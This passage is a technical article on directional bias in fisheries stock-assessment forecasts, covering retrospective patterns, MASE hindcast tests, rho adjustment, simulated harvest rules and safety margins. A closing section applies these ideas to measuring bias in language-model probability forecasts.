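| JABBA, a biomass model | Follows total biomass in a single area, without ages | 2 and 4 |

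Forecasts three years ahead were worse, particularly from Stock Synthesis and JABBA. ASPM-R still predicted well in region 1, the core of the stock's range, and in region 3. With all the series pooled, the errors of Stock Synthesis became larger and more biased the further ahead it forecast. JABBA's errors were less scattered but also biased.

The model that used the most data had therefore forecast worse than a version that ignored some of the data. Kell and colleagues suspected that the cause was the length samples, which are noisy and which the base case uses as evidence of strong and weak year classes. To check, they reran Stock Synthesis with almost no weight on the lengths, and the results became very similar to those of ASPM-R.

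This test is more informative than reducing a retrospective pattern by changing weights, because the researchers scored the forecasts against catch rates that the model had not used. But it still favors ASPM-R to some extent. A model that doesn't have to fit the lengths can follow the catch rates closely, and the score depends only on catch rates. If the lengths reflected the fish population accurately and the catch rates were misleading, ASPM-R could still have scored better.

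The researchers concluded that the base case gave too much weight to the length data, that a good model for this stock needs both ages and regions, and that the fishery needs better length samples. They did not propose simply replacing the base case with ASPM-R. They also suggested using forecast scores to weight several models instead of picking one. Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues later took up that idea in *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* for Indian Ocean albacore, whose model has 1,440 versions. The official 2024 yellowfin assessment still used Stock Synthesis, with revised settings for growth, natural mortality and maturity.

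### What MASE measures and what it hides

Kell and colleagues scored the forecasts with the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average of |forecast − observed| / average of |naive forecast − observed|

The vertical bars mean the sign is dropped. A score of 0.5 means the model's average error is half that of the naive forecast, and a score above 1 means repeating the last value would have been more accurate. Because MASE is a ratio, an analyst can use it to compare forecast accuracy across series in different units.

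Dropping the sign of each forecast error removes the information most needed to detect directional bias. In the invented example below, an index falls from 10 to 6 over five years, and two models forecast the last four values.

| Year | Observed | Naive forecast | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
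| Average absolute error | | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MASE | | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean signed error | | +1 | +1.5 | 0 |

Both models have a MASE of 1.5. But if managers set catches in proportion to the forecasts, Model A would lead them to allow 20% too much catch over the four years, while Model B's errors would cancel out. The mean signed error, the average of forecast minus observed, distinguishes the two models.

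A model with a consistent optimistic bias can also pass. In this example, the naive forecast is too high every year because repeating the last value always overestimates a falling stock. A model whose forecasts are each 0.8 too high would get a MASE of 0.8, which is a pass. MASE is therefore a lenient test of optimism when a stock is declining, which is when optimism does the most harm.

MASE also depends on how much the series varies from year to year. In an assessment of North Atlantic mako sharks by Carvalho and colleagues, the model predicted one catch-rate series with an average error of about 9% and another with about 13%. The second series had the lower, and therefore better, MASE (0.76 against 0.89) because it varied more, which made the naive forecast less accurate.

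The denominator in the formula above is based on the naive forecast's errors in the test years. A US Research Track Working Group on state-space models recommends the original definition by Hyndman and Koehler (2006), which uses the naive forecast's errors in the earlier data used to fit the model. If the index had moved by only 0.5 a year before the cut-off, a model with errors of 0.8 would score 1.6 under the original definition and fail.

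Analysts should therefore report both MASE and the mean signed error, separately for depleted and healthy stocks, since opposite biases in the two groups can cancel. To compare stocks of different sizes, they can use log ratios, as in the worldwide comparison. They should group stocks by their condition at the cut-off date, using an average over several years or a different survey, because noise in a single index value could affect both the grouping and the forecast error.

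Sorting leaves fewer forecasts in each group. Even a single series often has few observations to test against. The worst MASE in the mako assessment, 3.27, came from only two. Analysts will usually have to pool many stocks before they can learn much from the signed error.

### When the observations are wrong

Kell and Winker (2023) point out in *Model validation for the selection and weighting of stock assessment scenarios* that a catch-rate index is itself the output of a statistical model, meant to remove the effects of changes in vessels, gear and target species. The index is therefore not a direct observation of the fish, and if the model is faulty, forecasts that reproduce the fault will score better in the hindcast test.

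The yellowfin assessment later had this problem. In 2021, scientists of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC), through which governments manage the stock, estimated spawning biomass at 0.87 times the level that supports the largest sustainable catch. The 2024 assessment put it at 1.32 times that level, so the stock was no longer overfished. IOTC's *Executive Summary* (2024) called the new model a marked improvement, citing several diagnostic tests. But it reported that the new model's biomass ratio for 2021 would have been 23% lower with the 2021 catch-rate index, and that nobody could explain why that index differed from the new one.

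IOTC (2025) attributed the good result mainly to the new index, and the change largely to the statistical adjustment. According to IOTC (2026), a review then found that the index for part of the western region had methodological errors and that the 2024 version had included data from the Arabian Sea. The revised index follows the earlier ones more closely, and Correa, Merino and Urtizberea (2025) updated the assessment with it. Before the revision, a hindcast test on the 2024 index would have scored forecasts against faulty values, and a model that tracked the real stock could have scored worse than one that followed the index.

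The recovery may have been real despite the errors. In exploratory runs in 2024, the catch data implied a recent 21% rise in biomass and the length data an 11% rise, although the new index implied a 79% rise. The commission has since eased its restrictions and agreed on a catch limit and national quotas for 2027–28, according to Mongabay's *Indian Ocean tuna regulator eases yellowfin fishing curbs amid sustainability concerns* (2026).

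Even a correctly calculated index can mislead if catch rates stay high while the stock shrinks. Suppose the stock falls from 100 to 64 to 36, and the index falls in line with the stock's square root, from 10 to 8 to 6. A model that assumes the index is proportional to the stock and forecasts index values of 8 and 6 has a MASE of zero and no signed error, but it estimates the final stock at 60 instead of 36.

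The best check is again a second series, such as a research survey, but the two series may conflict. Kell and Winker fitted a model of Atlantic blue shark to catch rates from seven countries or territories, and it could predict only the Moroccan series. When they left out the Japanese and Spanish series, it could also predict the Portuguese one. Yet the model could predict the Japanese and Spanish series when fitted to each alone. An analyst could therefore improve the score by dropping whichever series conflict with the rest. Reports should list any series the analyst left out and show how well the final model predicts those too.

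### Later information, short horizons and quiet years

A hindcast test is too easy if the forecast uses information from after the cut-off. In the yellowfin test, all three models had the later catches. ASPM-R was not fitted to the length data, but it took its assumptions about which sizes of fish the fleets catch from the full model, which was. Real forecasts, made without this later information, would have scored worse. The later information probably doesn't explain why Stock Synthesis did worse, since that model had the later lengths as well.

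Removing every later observation doesn't solve the problem completely. Like peels, the test still uses recalculated versions of the older data and a model that scientists designed with hindsight. The strictest test uses archived data and the model version of the time, or forecasts that someone published before the outcome. (Tests of AI forecasters on past events have a similar problem, because the training data may contain the outcomes.)

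A forecast horizon can be too short to reveal a bias. Compared with the full model, the yellowfin base case tended to underestimate spawning biomass relative to its target one year ahead, but it overestimated recent spawning biomass three years ahead. A manager who saw only the one-year result would have expected the three-year forecasts to be too low as well.

Longer horizons also make MASE easier to pass, because Kell and colleagues compare a three-year forecast with a three-year-old observation. In the falling series above, the naive forecast is 3 too high after three years. A model whose forecasts are 2.4 too high passes with a MASE of 0.8, although it predicts 9.4 when the index is 7 and 8.4 when it is 6. There is too little history to test forecasts for long-term rebuilding plans. The 2024 yellowfin projections run for ten years, and an index that starts in 1975 allows at most four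 non-overlapping ten-year forecasts.

A good forecasting record is also weak evidence of how a model will perform under conditions that the record does not contain. Kell and colleagues adopt four requirements for a testable model from Hodges and Dewar (1992). The system must be observable, there must be enough informative data, and the system's structure must stay constant both over time and under changes that the model leaves out. Northern cod stopped meeting the last two requirements when natural mortality rose sharply in the early 1990s. A model could have forecast the cod surveys well through years of ordinary mortality and still have failed at the collapse. Analysts can partly allow for this by reporting separate scores for years in which the stock or its environment changed substantially, and by stating when there were no such years.

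### Passing several tests with a wrong model

Carvalho and colleagues recommend judging a model on four properties: whether the fitting procedure settles on a stable solution, how well the model fits the data, whether its estimates stay consistent as years of data are removed, and how well it forecasts. They advise against using any one of these alone to accept or reject a model. If a model fails a check, the analyst should explore other assumptions before going on.

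Their assessment of Pacific hake shows that these results can conflict. Mohn's rho was only −0.04, and the model predicted the average age of the fish well, with a MASE of 0.36 for the survey and 0.63 for the fishery. For the survey index of abundance, however, MASE was 1.07, so the model's forecasts were slightly worse than repeating the last survey's value. An analyst who checked only rho would have missed this weakness. But the score came from only four surveys, so it is weak evidence for rejecting the model.

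Kapur and colleagues used simulations, in which the true stock was known, to measure how well the hindcast test separates right from wrong models. Correct models passed 66% of the time, and models with four wrong settings passed 54% of the time. If a model is equally likely beforehand to be either kind, a pass raises the chance that it is correct from 50% to only 55%. Requiring a pass on every series would not help much because, if the results were independent, a correct model would pass on all five series in the study only about one time in eight.

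Some data series distinguished correct models from wrong ones better than others. In lightly fished stocks with steady reproduction, 56% of the correct models passed the test on the ages of fish in the survey, compared with 12% of those with four wrong settings. In heavily fished stocks with steady reproduction, the test on the survey's abundance index barely distinguished the two groups, with pass rates of 69% and 67% respectively. Each of these percentages comes from 16 models or fewer, but it still seems worth testing forecasts of age as well as abundance.

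Other common checks were also easy to pass. None of the models exceeded the usual limit for errors in fitting the data, and most of the badly wrong ones passed a test for runs of errors in the same direction. Convergence, where the fitting procedure reaches a stable solution, was the strongest indicator. All the correct models converged, but in heavily fished stocks only 50% to 69% of the models with four wrong settings did.

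Kapur and colleagues advise combining diagnostics because nearly all the models that failed several tests were wrong. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because about 92% of the converged models in the study were wrong by design, so most models in almost any group of them would have been wrong.

The tests probably offer less protection in real assessments, because the simulated data were plentiful and unbiased, which Kapur and colleagues describe as a best case. They call for urgent research on how the tests perform when the model is right but the data are unrepresentative. They also warn against switching to a simpler model just because it passes more tests.

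## Deciding what to do when the errors lean one way

Warning signs such as a large Mohn's rho or a run of high forecasts often appear shortly before a manager has to set the next quota. Scientists rarely have time to find the cause, and for some stocks they never agree on one. The manager still has to set a quota, and the options range from slightly correcting the estimate to closing the fishery.

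### Dividing by one plus rho

The quickest correction uses rho to make the expected revision in advance:

adjusted biomass = estimated biomass / (1 + rho)

Rho was 0.218 in the earlier worked example. If the full model estimates the 2025 stock at 110,000 tonnes, the adjusted estimate is about 90,000 tonnes, and a 20% harvest rule gives a catch of about 18,000 tonnes instead of 22,000.

Rho adjustment takes minutes and requires no theory about what causes the errors. But it only corrects for the expected next revision, so if the estimate is too low, adjusting for a positive rho moves it further from the true stock size. It also does not correct an error that is the same proportion every year.

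The adjustment also creates a break in the time series. The full model in the example puts the 2024 stock at 80, so the stock seems to have grown by 38% in a year without the adjustment and by 13% with it. Neither figure is reliable, because the 2024 estimate draws on only one later year of data and may also be revised down.

### When the rules call for an adjustment

*Data-rich but model-resistant* (Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a numerical test used by scientists in the north-eastern United States. They calculate the adjusted values for spawning biomass and fishing mortality. If either lies outside the 90% confidence interval of its unadjusted estimate, they use the adjusted values to judge the stock's status and calculate the catch advice.

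This test can leave a less certain assessment uncorrected even though its past estimates were too high by just as much as those of a more certain one. If the estimate of 110 has an interval of 95 to 127, the adjusted value of 90 is outside it and the quota is reduced. The quota would stay the same with an interval of 80 to 150, because 90 is inside it.

The region has no formal limit on rho for rejecting an assessment, but large positive values that persisted over several assessments played an important part in review panels' decisions to reject the models for Atlantic mackerel, witch flounder, and Georges Bank cod and yellowtail flounder. Scientists must now name a back-up method in advance for every age-based assessment, and it has to be simple enough to need only a minor review.

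ICES leaves more to the judgment of its working groups. In November 2019 it held a *Workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments* to develop guidelines, and its *WGCHAIRS Report 2020* (2020) lists the main recommendations. Consistency matters most, so a large rho caused by one odd year should count for less than a steady lean in one direction. Working groups should weigh the pattern together with other diagnostics. A strong and consistent pattern "can be the basis" for adjusting the catch advice or downgrading the assessment, but neither step is required. Downgrading means treating the stock as one with poorer information and using a simpler method.

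Sometimes correcting the bias would not change the advice. In its June 2025 advice for cod in the western English Channel and southern Celtic Seas, ICES noted that the assessment tends to overestimate spawning biomass but wrote that this did not affect the advice.

The US and ICES guidelines have also led to opposite conclusions about whether to adjust the same assessments. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which US coastal states manage shared stocks, therefore drew up its own decision tree in its *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document* (2024). Analysts first check whether rho is outside the usual limits and whether the adjusted value is outside the 90% interval. If both are, they adjust the estimate. If neither is, they leave it alone unless most of the recent peels, or the previous assessment's terminal estimate, are outside the current model's interval. The remaining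 cases depend on whether the pattern is optimistic, what else is known about the stock and its management, and whether an adjustment would change the stock's official status in a way that other evidence contradicts.

One of the commission's worked examples concerns a fish that lives up to nine years. Its rho for spawning biomass is 0.22, within the limit of 0.30 for short-lived species, but the adjusted value is outside the interval. The assessment shows two unusually large year classes just before the final year. The previous assessment had shown the same pattern, and later data lowered the estimates of those year classes. The commission recommends an adjustment, mainly because the next three years' quotas would depend heavily on fish that may not exist.

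### Averaging models, and "Rose" against "Rho"

Another option is to average the results of several models. Like taking the midpoint between the two northern cod indices, this removes a bias only when the errors are in opposite directions. Models of one stock usually share the same catch records and surveys, so their errors can lean the same way.

A more ambitious version, which Legault's *Rose vs. Rho* (2020) calls the Rose approach, averages only models that have no retrospective pattern. The analyst changes the data, the parameter values or the assumptions in several ways that each remove the pattern, and bases the advice on the whole set. Unlike rho adjustment, this gives a continuous history of the stock under each model, but it takes a lot of time and the histories can differ widely. Neither approach identifies the cause of the pattern. Legault prefers Rose where time and expertise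 are plentiful, and rho adjustment elsewhere. He suggests that managers who use rho adjustment should consider changing their safety margin to allow for the difference between the two approaches' results. According to ASMFC, nobody had tested Rose in simulations as of January 2024.

Cod in the Gulf of Maine illustrates how far the histories can diverge. Huynh and colleagues built three versions of the stock, described earlier, that each removed most of the pattern. They differ greatly in how much fishing the stock can stand:

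| Assumed cause of the pattern | Fishing rate above which overfishing occurs | Largest sustainable catch (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported catch | 0.17 | 9,198 |
| Higher natural mortality | 0.11 | 657 |
| Both | 0.15 | 1,436 |

The average of the three catches is 3,764 tonnes. That is less than half of what the stock could supply if the cause is unreported catch, and nearly six times what it could supply if the cause is natural mortality. When the explanations imply such different catches, the average may not be close to any of them. Real advice would start from the current stock rather than these long-run figures, but it would face the same difficulty.

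### Trying the rules on simulated cod

If nobody can tell which explanation is right, an analyst can use closed-loop simulation to find a harvest rule that does tolerably well under all of them. The analyst treats one version of the stock as the truth, generates noisy catch and survey data from it, and fits the assessment model to those data alone. The analyst then applies the harvest rule to the model's estimate, removes the resulting catch from the simulated stock, and repeats the cycle over decades of simulated time. Because the true stock is known throughout, the analyst can score the rule by what happened to the fish and the catches.

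Huynh and colleagues ran each version for 50 years with a new assessment every three years, and repeated this 100 times. The catch limit was the estimated biomass multiplied by three-quarters of a standard target fishing rate. They tested five rules for cod, based on two models already proposed for management. One model keeps natural mortality at 0.2, and the other lets it rise to 0.4. Four of the rules used one of these models, with or without rho adjustment, and the fifth averaged the two unadjusted catches. For comparison, they ran an ideal rule, set with perfect knowledge of the right fishing rate, which avoided overfishing more than 99% of the time.

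None of the five came close to that in every version. The results depended mainly on the true cause:

- When unreported catch was the only cause, both rules based on the rising-mortality model rebuilt the stock to more than half the level that supports the largest sustainable catch. Overfishing was frequent under the other three rules.
- When natural mortality had risen, with or without unreported catch, all five rules led to overfishing more often than not. The stock generally crashed without rho adjustment, and adjustment prevented the crashes.

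The average of the two models performed better than one and worse than the other when unreported catch was the cause, and it did not prevent the crashes when mortality had risen. Huynh and colleagues therefore recommend the adjusted rules for avoiding the worst outcomes, but say that cod would also need a lower target fishing rate.

Their figures suggest the reason is that the target fishing rate was too high. Three-quarters of that rate is about 0.13 for either cod model, but the overfishing limit under higher natural mortality is 0.11, so even a perfect estimate of the stock would have led to overfishing.

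Rho adjustment can also raise the catch. In the simulations with unreported catch, the rising-mortality model sometimes developed a negative rho as the stock recovered. Huynh and colleagues show one run with a rho of −0.24, where the adjustment divides the biomass estimate by 0.76 and so raises it by 32%. This may be why overfishing was slightly more common with adjustment than without it for that model, although adjustment reduced fishing faster at first.

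### Pollock, where the correction mostly cost catch

The same team tested five corresponding rules on New England pollock. Large pollock can outswim the survey net, so the uncertainty was about the survey. One assessment model assumes that the survey catches the oldest fish half as efficiently as the ages it catches best, and the other assumes that it catches both equally efficiently. The three simulated versions set this relative efficiency at 5%, 50% and 100%. Both assessment models had a positive rho, as with cod.

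This time, under every rule, the stock was likely to stay above half the level that supports the largest sustainable catch. Rho adjustment reduced overfishing in almost all cases, but it mainly lowered catches in the first decade. The unadjusted rule based on full survey efficiency also lowered early catches, and it left the stock well above the level that supports the largest sustainable catch.

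Errors were less dangerous for pollock than for cod. Three-quarters of the target rate for pollock was about 0.27, below the overfishing limit of 0.41 to 0.44 in all three versions. The largest sustainable catch ranged only from 11,909 to 18,017 tonnes, compared with a fourteenfold range for cod. A positive rho meant potential collapse for cod and some lost income for pollock, so the size of rho alone is a poor guide to how strongly a manager should react.

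The choice of rule also affects how soon anyone learns the cause. Huynh and colleagues checked whether two later measurements, the share of mature fish in the survey and the new value of rho, could identify which version of the stock was real. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For cod, the measurements identified the right version 50% to 80% of the time under either adjusted rule or the unadjusted rising-mortality rule, but less than half the time under the other two. Lower fishing let older fish return if the cause was unreported catch, but they stayed scarce if it was natural mortality. For pollock, the measurements often did little better than guessing.

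### Replacing the model with a survey rule

When a US review panel rejects a model, managers ignore the model's catch advice and usually use a simpler method based on surveys. One such rule takes the average catch of the last three years and adjusts it by the survey trend. It doesn't estimate the size of the stock, so it cannot overestimate it. For example, if the average catch was 1,000 tonnes and the smoothed survey index is falling by 10% a year, the new catch is 900 tonnes.

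Legault and colleagues tested whether such rules are safer. They simulated stocks in which unreported catch or rising natural mortality produced a rho of about 0.5, then managed them for 40 years using either one of 13 simple methods or the rho-adjusted model. They ran each method 1,000 times in each of 16 scenarios.

No method was best everywhere. The rule described above, a similar one, and one that kept the recent harvest rate all did well overall. Five of the 13 methods led to heavy overfishing on average. The rho-adjusted model kept average fishing below the overfishing limit and did better than several of the methods that would have replaced it. Rejecting a model for its large rho can therefore lead to worse advice. The study did not test the model without adjustment, so it doesn't show how much of the good performance came from the adjustment.

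One of the 13 methods was an ensemble that took the median catch from eight of the others. It led to overfishing on average, which is unsurprising, since four of those eight methods did so when used alone.

Unreported catch also made the better survey rules fail when the stock was already depleted. In those simulations, boats reported only a fifth of what they caught, so when the advice was 900 tonnes, they actually caught 4,500. The reported catch matched the advice, so a manager would have seen a fleet keeping to its quota while the stock failed to recover.

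New England's record suggests that changing methods can replace one bias with another. According to the *GF Catch Advice Phase 3 report*, a study of the region's groundfish, catch targets from age-based models were frequently too high, while those from survey-based methods were often too low. A follow-up, the *GF Catch Advice Phase 4 report*, lists holding the catch target fixed between assessments among the alternatives that worked. With a fixed target, a forecast recovery can't raise the quota until a new assessment has checked whether the stock recovered.

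### Safety margins and closures

A fixed margin is the simplest option. For herring in the western English Channel and Bristol Channel, where catches are the only data, ICES took 20% off its advice for 2026 and 2027, leaving at most 154 tonnes. The three-quarters factor in the New England rule is a 25% margin.

A 20% cut cancels an overestimate of up to 25%, since 1.25 × 0.80 = 1, and a 25% cut cancels one of up to 33%. In the worldwide comparison, 17% of old estimates were more than 50% too high judged by the latest ones, so neither cut would have been enough for those. Legault and colleagues ran their simple methods with and without an extra 25% cut. The cut lowered fishing for every method, but the five worst still led to overfishing. For methods that were already cautious, it only reduced the catch further.

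The last option is to stop fishing. According to the *Workshop on guidelines and methods for the evaluation of rebuilding plans (WKREBUILD)* (2020), ICES has regularly recommended zero catch and a rebuilding plan when a stock is below its limit and has no prospect of getting back above it within a short-term forecast. For example, ICES advised no catch of western Baltic herring in 2026 in *Herring (Clupea harengus) in subdivisions 20–24, spring spawners* (2025).

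A closure gives the strongest protection against an overestimate, because the catch no longer depends on the estimate. But it does little for a stock that is dying mainly from causes other than fishing, and it puts people out of work. It also cuts off catch data, so managers may find it hard to tell when to reopen. The 2020 ICES chairs' report calls for advice sheets to include monitoring quotas, which allow a limited catch so that data keep coming in.

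### When one kind of error costs more

How cautious a manager should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that every tonne by which the manager's working figure exceeds the true stock costs four times as much as every tonne by which it falls short. Let p be the probability that the true stock is below the working figure. Raising the figure by one tonne then adds an expected cost of 4 × p and saves 1 × (1 − p). It pays to keep raising the figure until the two are equal:

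4p = 1 − p, so p = 1/5

The manager should therefore act on the 20th percentile, the value with a 20% chance that the true stock is lower. In general:

percentile = cost of underestimating / (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

If the stock is most likely around 100, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 20, the 20th percentile is about 83. With equal costs the manager would use the median, 100. (The same arithmetic can set an alarm threshold for an AI forecast.)

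Choosing the cost ratio is as much a political decision as a scientific one, because it weighs fishers' current income against the risk to the stock. The ratio also depends on the state of the stock. An extra tonne of overestimation does more damage to a stock near collapse than to a healthy one, so the right percentile is lower for depleted stocks.

The rule works only if the distribution is calibrated, meaning that the true stock falls below the 20th percentile one time in five. Suppose a calibrated distribution is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, but the model's is centred on 130 with the same spread. The model's 20th percentile is 113, and the chance that the true stock is lower than that is about 74%, although the manager believes it is 20%. A 74% chance would be right for somebody who thought underestimating was about three times as bad as overestimating, but this manager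 thinks overestimating is worse. If the model is also overconfident, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, its 20th percentile is 122 and the chance that the true stock is lower rises to 86%.

So the manager first has to move the centre of the distribution and then choose the percentile. Rho adjustment is one way to move the centre, but it has the weaknesses described above. The corrected distribution should usually be wider than the model's own, because nobody knows the exact size of the shift. According to ASMFC, the official US probabilities of overfishing include the uncertainty within the main model but leave out the uncertainty from the retrospective pattern.

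### When caution is counted twice

Fishers can fairly object that each of these corrections reduces their catch, and that several may apply at once for the same reason. This happened in simulations by Legault and colleagues when natural mortality had risen. The model still used the old, lower mortality rate, which by itself tends to make biomass estimates and catch advice too low. The rho adjustment then reduced the advice further, typically to very light fishing.

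The unequal-cost rule can measure the duplication. In the example above, the 20th percentile, 83, already allows in full for overestimates being four times as bad as underestimates. If an official then takes off another 25% "to be safe", the working figure drops to about 62, which is the 3rd percentile. That would be right only if overestimating were about 32 times as bad as underestimating, a ratio few managers would defend if they had to state it.

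Two reductions can serve different purposes. Rho adjustment corrects the expected error, the percentile allows for errors in one direction doing more harm than errors in the other, and a lower target rate may reflect a less productive stock, as for Gulf of Maine cod. A manager can keep these separate by starting from the model's estimate and listing each reduction with its size and reason. If two reductions have the same reason, the manager should probably remove one.

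The list also helps when circumstances change. If scientists find the cause of a pattern and fix the model, rho falls towards zero and the adjustment shrinks automatically. But a fixed margin added for the same pattern stays until somebody remembers why it is there and removes it.

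## Measuring the direction of error in AI forecasts

If an AI model gives a dam a 10% chance of failing this year, an analyst will know by the end of December whether the dam failed. The analyst can then score the forecast much as in a fisheries hindcast test, but against the event itself rather than an index of it. The direction of error should be easier to measure for AI forecasts than for fish stocks, but most published scores leave it out.

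### Why the usual scores hide the direction

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score. The analyst subtracts the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast probability p, squares the result and averages over all questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

On the Brier score, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The other common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), checks whether events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and for each bin finds the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

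Squaring removes the direction of an error, and so does averaging the sizes of the gaps. The mean signed error, which the survey forecasts above also needed, keeps it:

mean signed error = average of (p − o)

A positive value means the forecaster overestimates the probability of "yes". In the invented example below, three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and half of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | ECE | Mean signed error |
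|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every question | 0.29 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| B | 30% on every question | 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 70% on 50 questions and 30% on the rest; half of each group happen | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Brier score does not show the direction of bias in a set of forecasts and is insensitive to its size. The score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the mean signed error, so a bias of 0.10 adds only 0.01.

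A forecaster can have zero signed error, however, and still have no skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance has perfect calibration and no signed error, but uses no information about the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is slightly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.01, but has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Analysts therefore need the Brier score to measure accuracy, in addition to the signed error, which shows only the direction of bias.

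### Three older models that leaned towards "yes"

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) calculated signed errors for three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The test used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, with outcomes between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question with some background and returned a single probability.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Mean signed error |
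|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.115 | +0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.079 | +0.071 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.149 | +0.140 |

All three overestimated "yes". If the questions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.017, so even Claude's lean is too large to be chance. GPT-4o's lean accounts for only 0.014 of its Brier score of 0.183. The ECE figures add something here, because each is close to the signed error. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel in the signed error but not in the ECE, so nearly all of the miscalibration must have been towards "yes". (GPT-4o's ECE is slightly below its signed error, which can't happen if both use the same averages. Using the midpoint of each bin in place of the average forecast could explain it.)

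A positive signed error can also come from excessive caution. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models pull their forecasts towards 50%. If a model gives 20% to events with a 10% chance and 80% to events with a 90% chance, its errors are +0.10 and −0.10. On a set of mostly unlikely events, this hedging looks like a lean towards "yes". But hedging doesn't change a 50% forecast, and Spiro found that events with forecasts near 50% typically happened less often than that, so hedging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

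Averaging several models would not have helped much. The average of these three still has a signed error of +0.110, since they all lean the same way. Averaging can reduce scatter, but less so when the errors move together, and Spiro found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

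Here k is the number of models and r is the correlation. Spiro gives 1.3 and concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with noise". That slightly overstates the case, because some of the correlation arises automatically from each model's error containing the same outcome. Two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have errors with a correlation of 0.86 if half the events happened. The three positive signed errors are better evidence of a shared fault than the correlation.

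These models are old, and most published results for newer ones don't include the direction of error. The best evidence of direction for newer models comes from a study of scientific forecasts, but interpreting it requires a distinction that is absent from Spiro's figures.

### Overestimating "yes" is not optimism

For a probability, the sign of an optimistic error depends on what "yes" means:

- If "yes" is the safe outcome, the optimistic error is p − o.
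- If "yes" is the harmful outcome, the optimistic error is o − p.

Suppose an inspector asks two models 100 questions about harm, such as "Will this plant have a serious leak this year?", and 100 about success, such as "Will this repair pass inspection by June?" Twenty plants leak and 70 repairs pass.

| | Harm questions | Success questions | Mean signed error | Mean optimistic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
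| What happened | 20% | 70% | | |
| Model A's average forecast | 30% | 80% | +0.10 | 0 |
| Model B's average forecast | 10% | 80% | 0 | +0.10 |

Model A overestimates the probability of "yes" by 0.10 for both leaks and repairs, which makes it pessimistic about leaks and optimistic about repairs. Model B has no overall bias towards "yes", but it makes both the plants and the repairs look safer than they are. An analyst who calculated only the mean signed error would correct Model A and approve Model B.

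Model A's mean optimistic error of zero isn't reassuring either, because an inspector who uses its forecasts to sign off repairs will approve too many, regardless of the model's errors on leaks. The mean also depends on the mix of questions. With 160 harm questions and 40 success questions, the same model would have a mean optimistic error of −0.06 and appear pessimistic. The analyst should therefore report results for the two kinds of question separately.

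Spiro did not code the questions this way, so the three positive figures do not show whether the models were optimistic. Analysts also cannot assume that harms and successes balance out in public question sets. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark for AI forecasters, in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from a database of armed conflict. Many of those are about whether conflict will increase, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would seem pessimistic.

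Someone has to label which outcome of each question is harmful, and should do so before seeing any forecasts. Having two people label the questions independently will catch most mistakes. Questions with no harmful outcome, such as sports results, can be left out. Some questions have no single correct label. For example, closing a polluting plant is good for the river but bad for the workers. In such cases, the label should reflect the harm that the overseer is responsible for preventing.

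### Asking the question in reverse

A lean towards "yes" can come from the wording alone, and an analyst can look for it without waiting for outcomes. "Will the plant have a serious leak this year?" becomes "Will the plant get through this year without a serious leak?" The two probabilities should add up to 1. If Model A gives 30% to the original and 90% to the reversed question, they add up to 1.20, and half of the excess is the lean:

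lean = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 2 = 0.10

Subtracting it from the first answer gives 20%, the true rate in this example. The correction assumes that the wording adds the same amount both times.

Model B would answer 10% to the original question and 90% to the reversed one. Because these add up to 100%, the comparison reveals no error, although Model B's estimate of the risk is half what it should be. The method detects inconsistency between the two answers, so it misses optimistic bias when they are consistent with each other.

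Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, ran a looser version of this test on six models. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 and wrote questions asking whether a particular result would appear by a certain date. The right answer to all 2,755 original questions was "yes". They also wrote 3,656 altered questions, for example by raising a threshold or adding a condition, and coded the answers as "no". The table shows how often each model answered "yes", calculated from its accuracy on the two sets.

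| Model | Original questions (answer "yes") | Altered questions (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 22% |

A good forecaster would have a high figure on the left and a low one on the right. These models said "yes" about equally often in both cases, though the rate differed between models. GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "no". GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions in the two studies. It overestimated "yes" on Spiro's questions, but here it rejected four-fifths of the advances that really happened. One study measured probabilities and the other yes-or-no answers. Even so, an overseer can't assume that a model's lean is the same everywhere, and needs to measure it on the kind of question they intend to ask.

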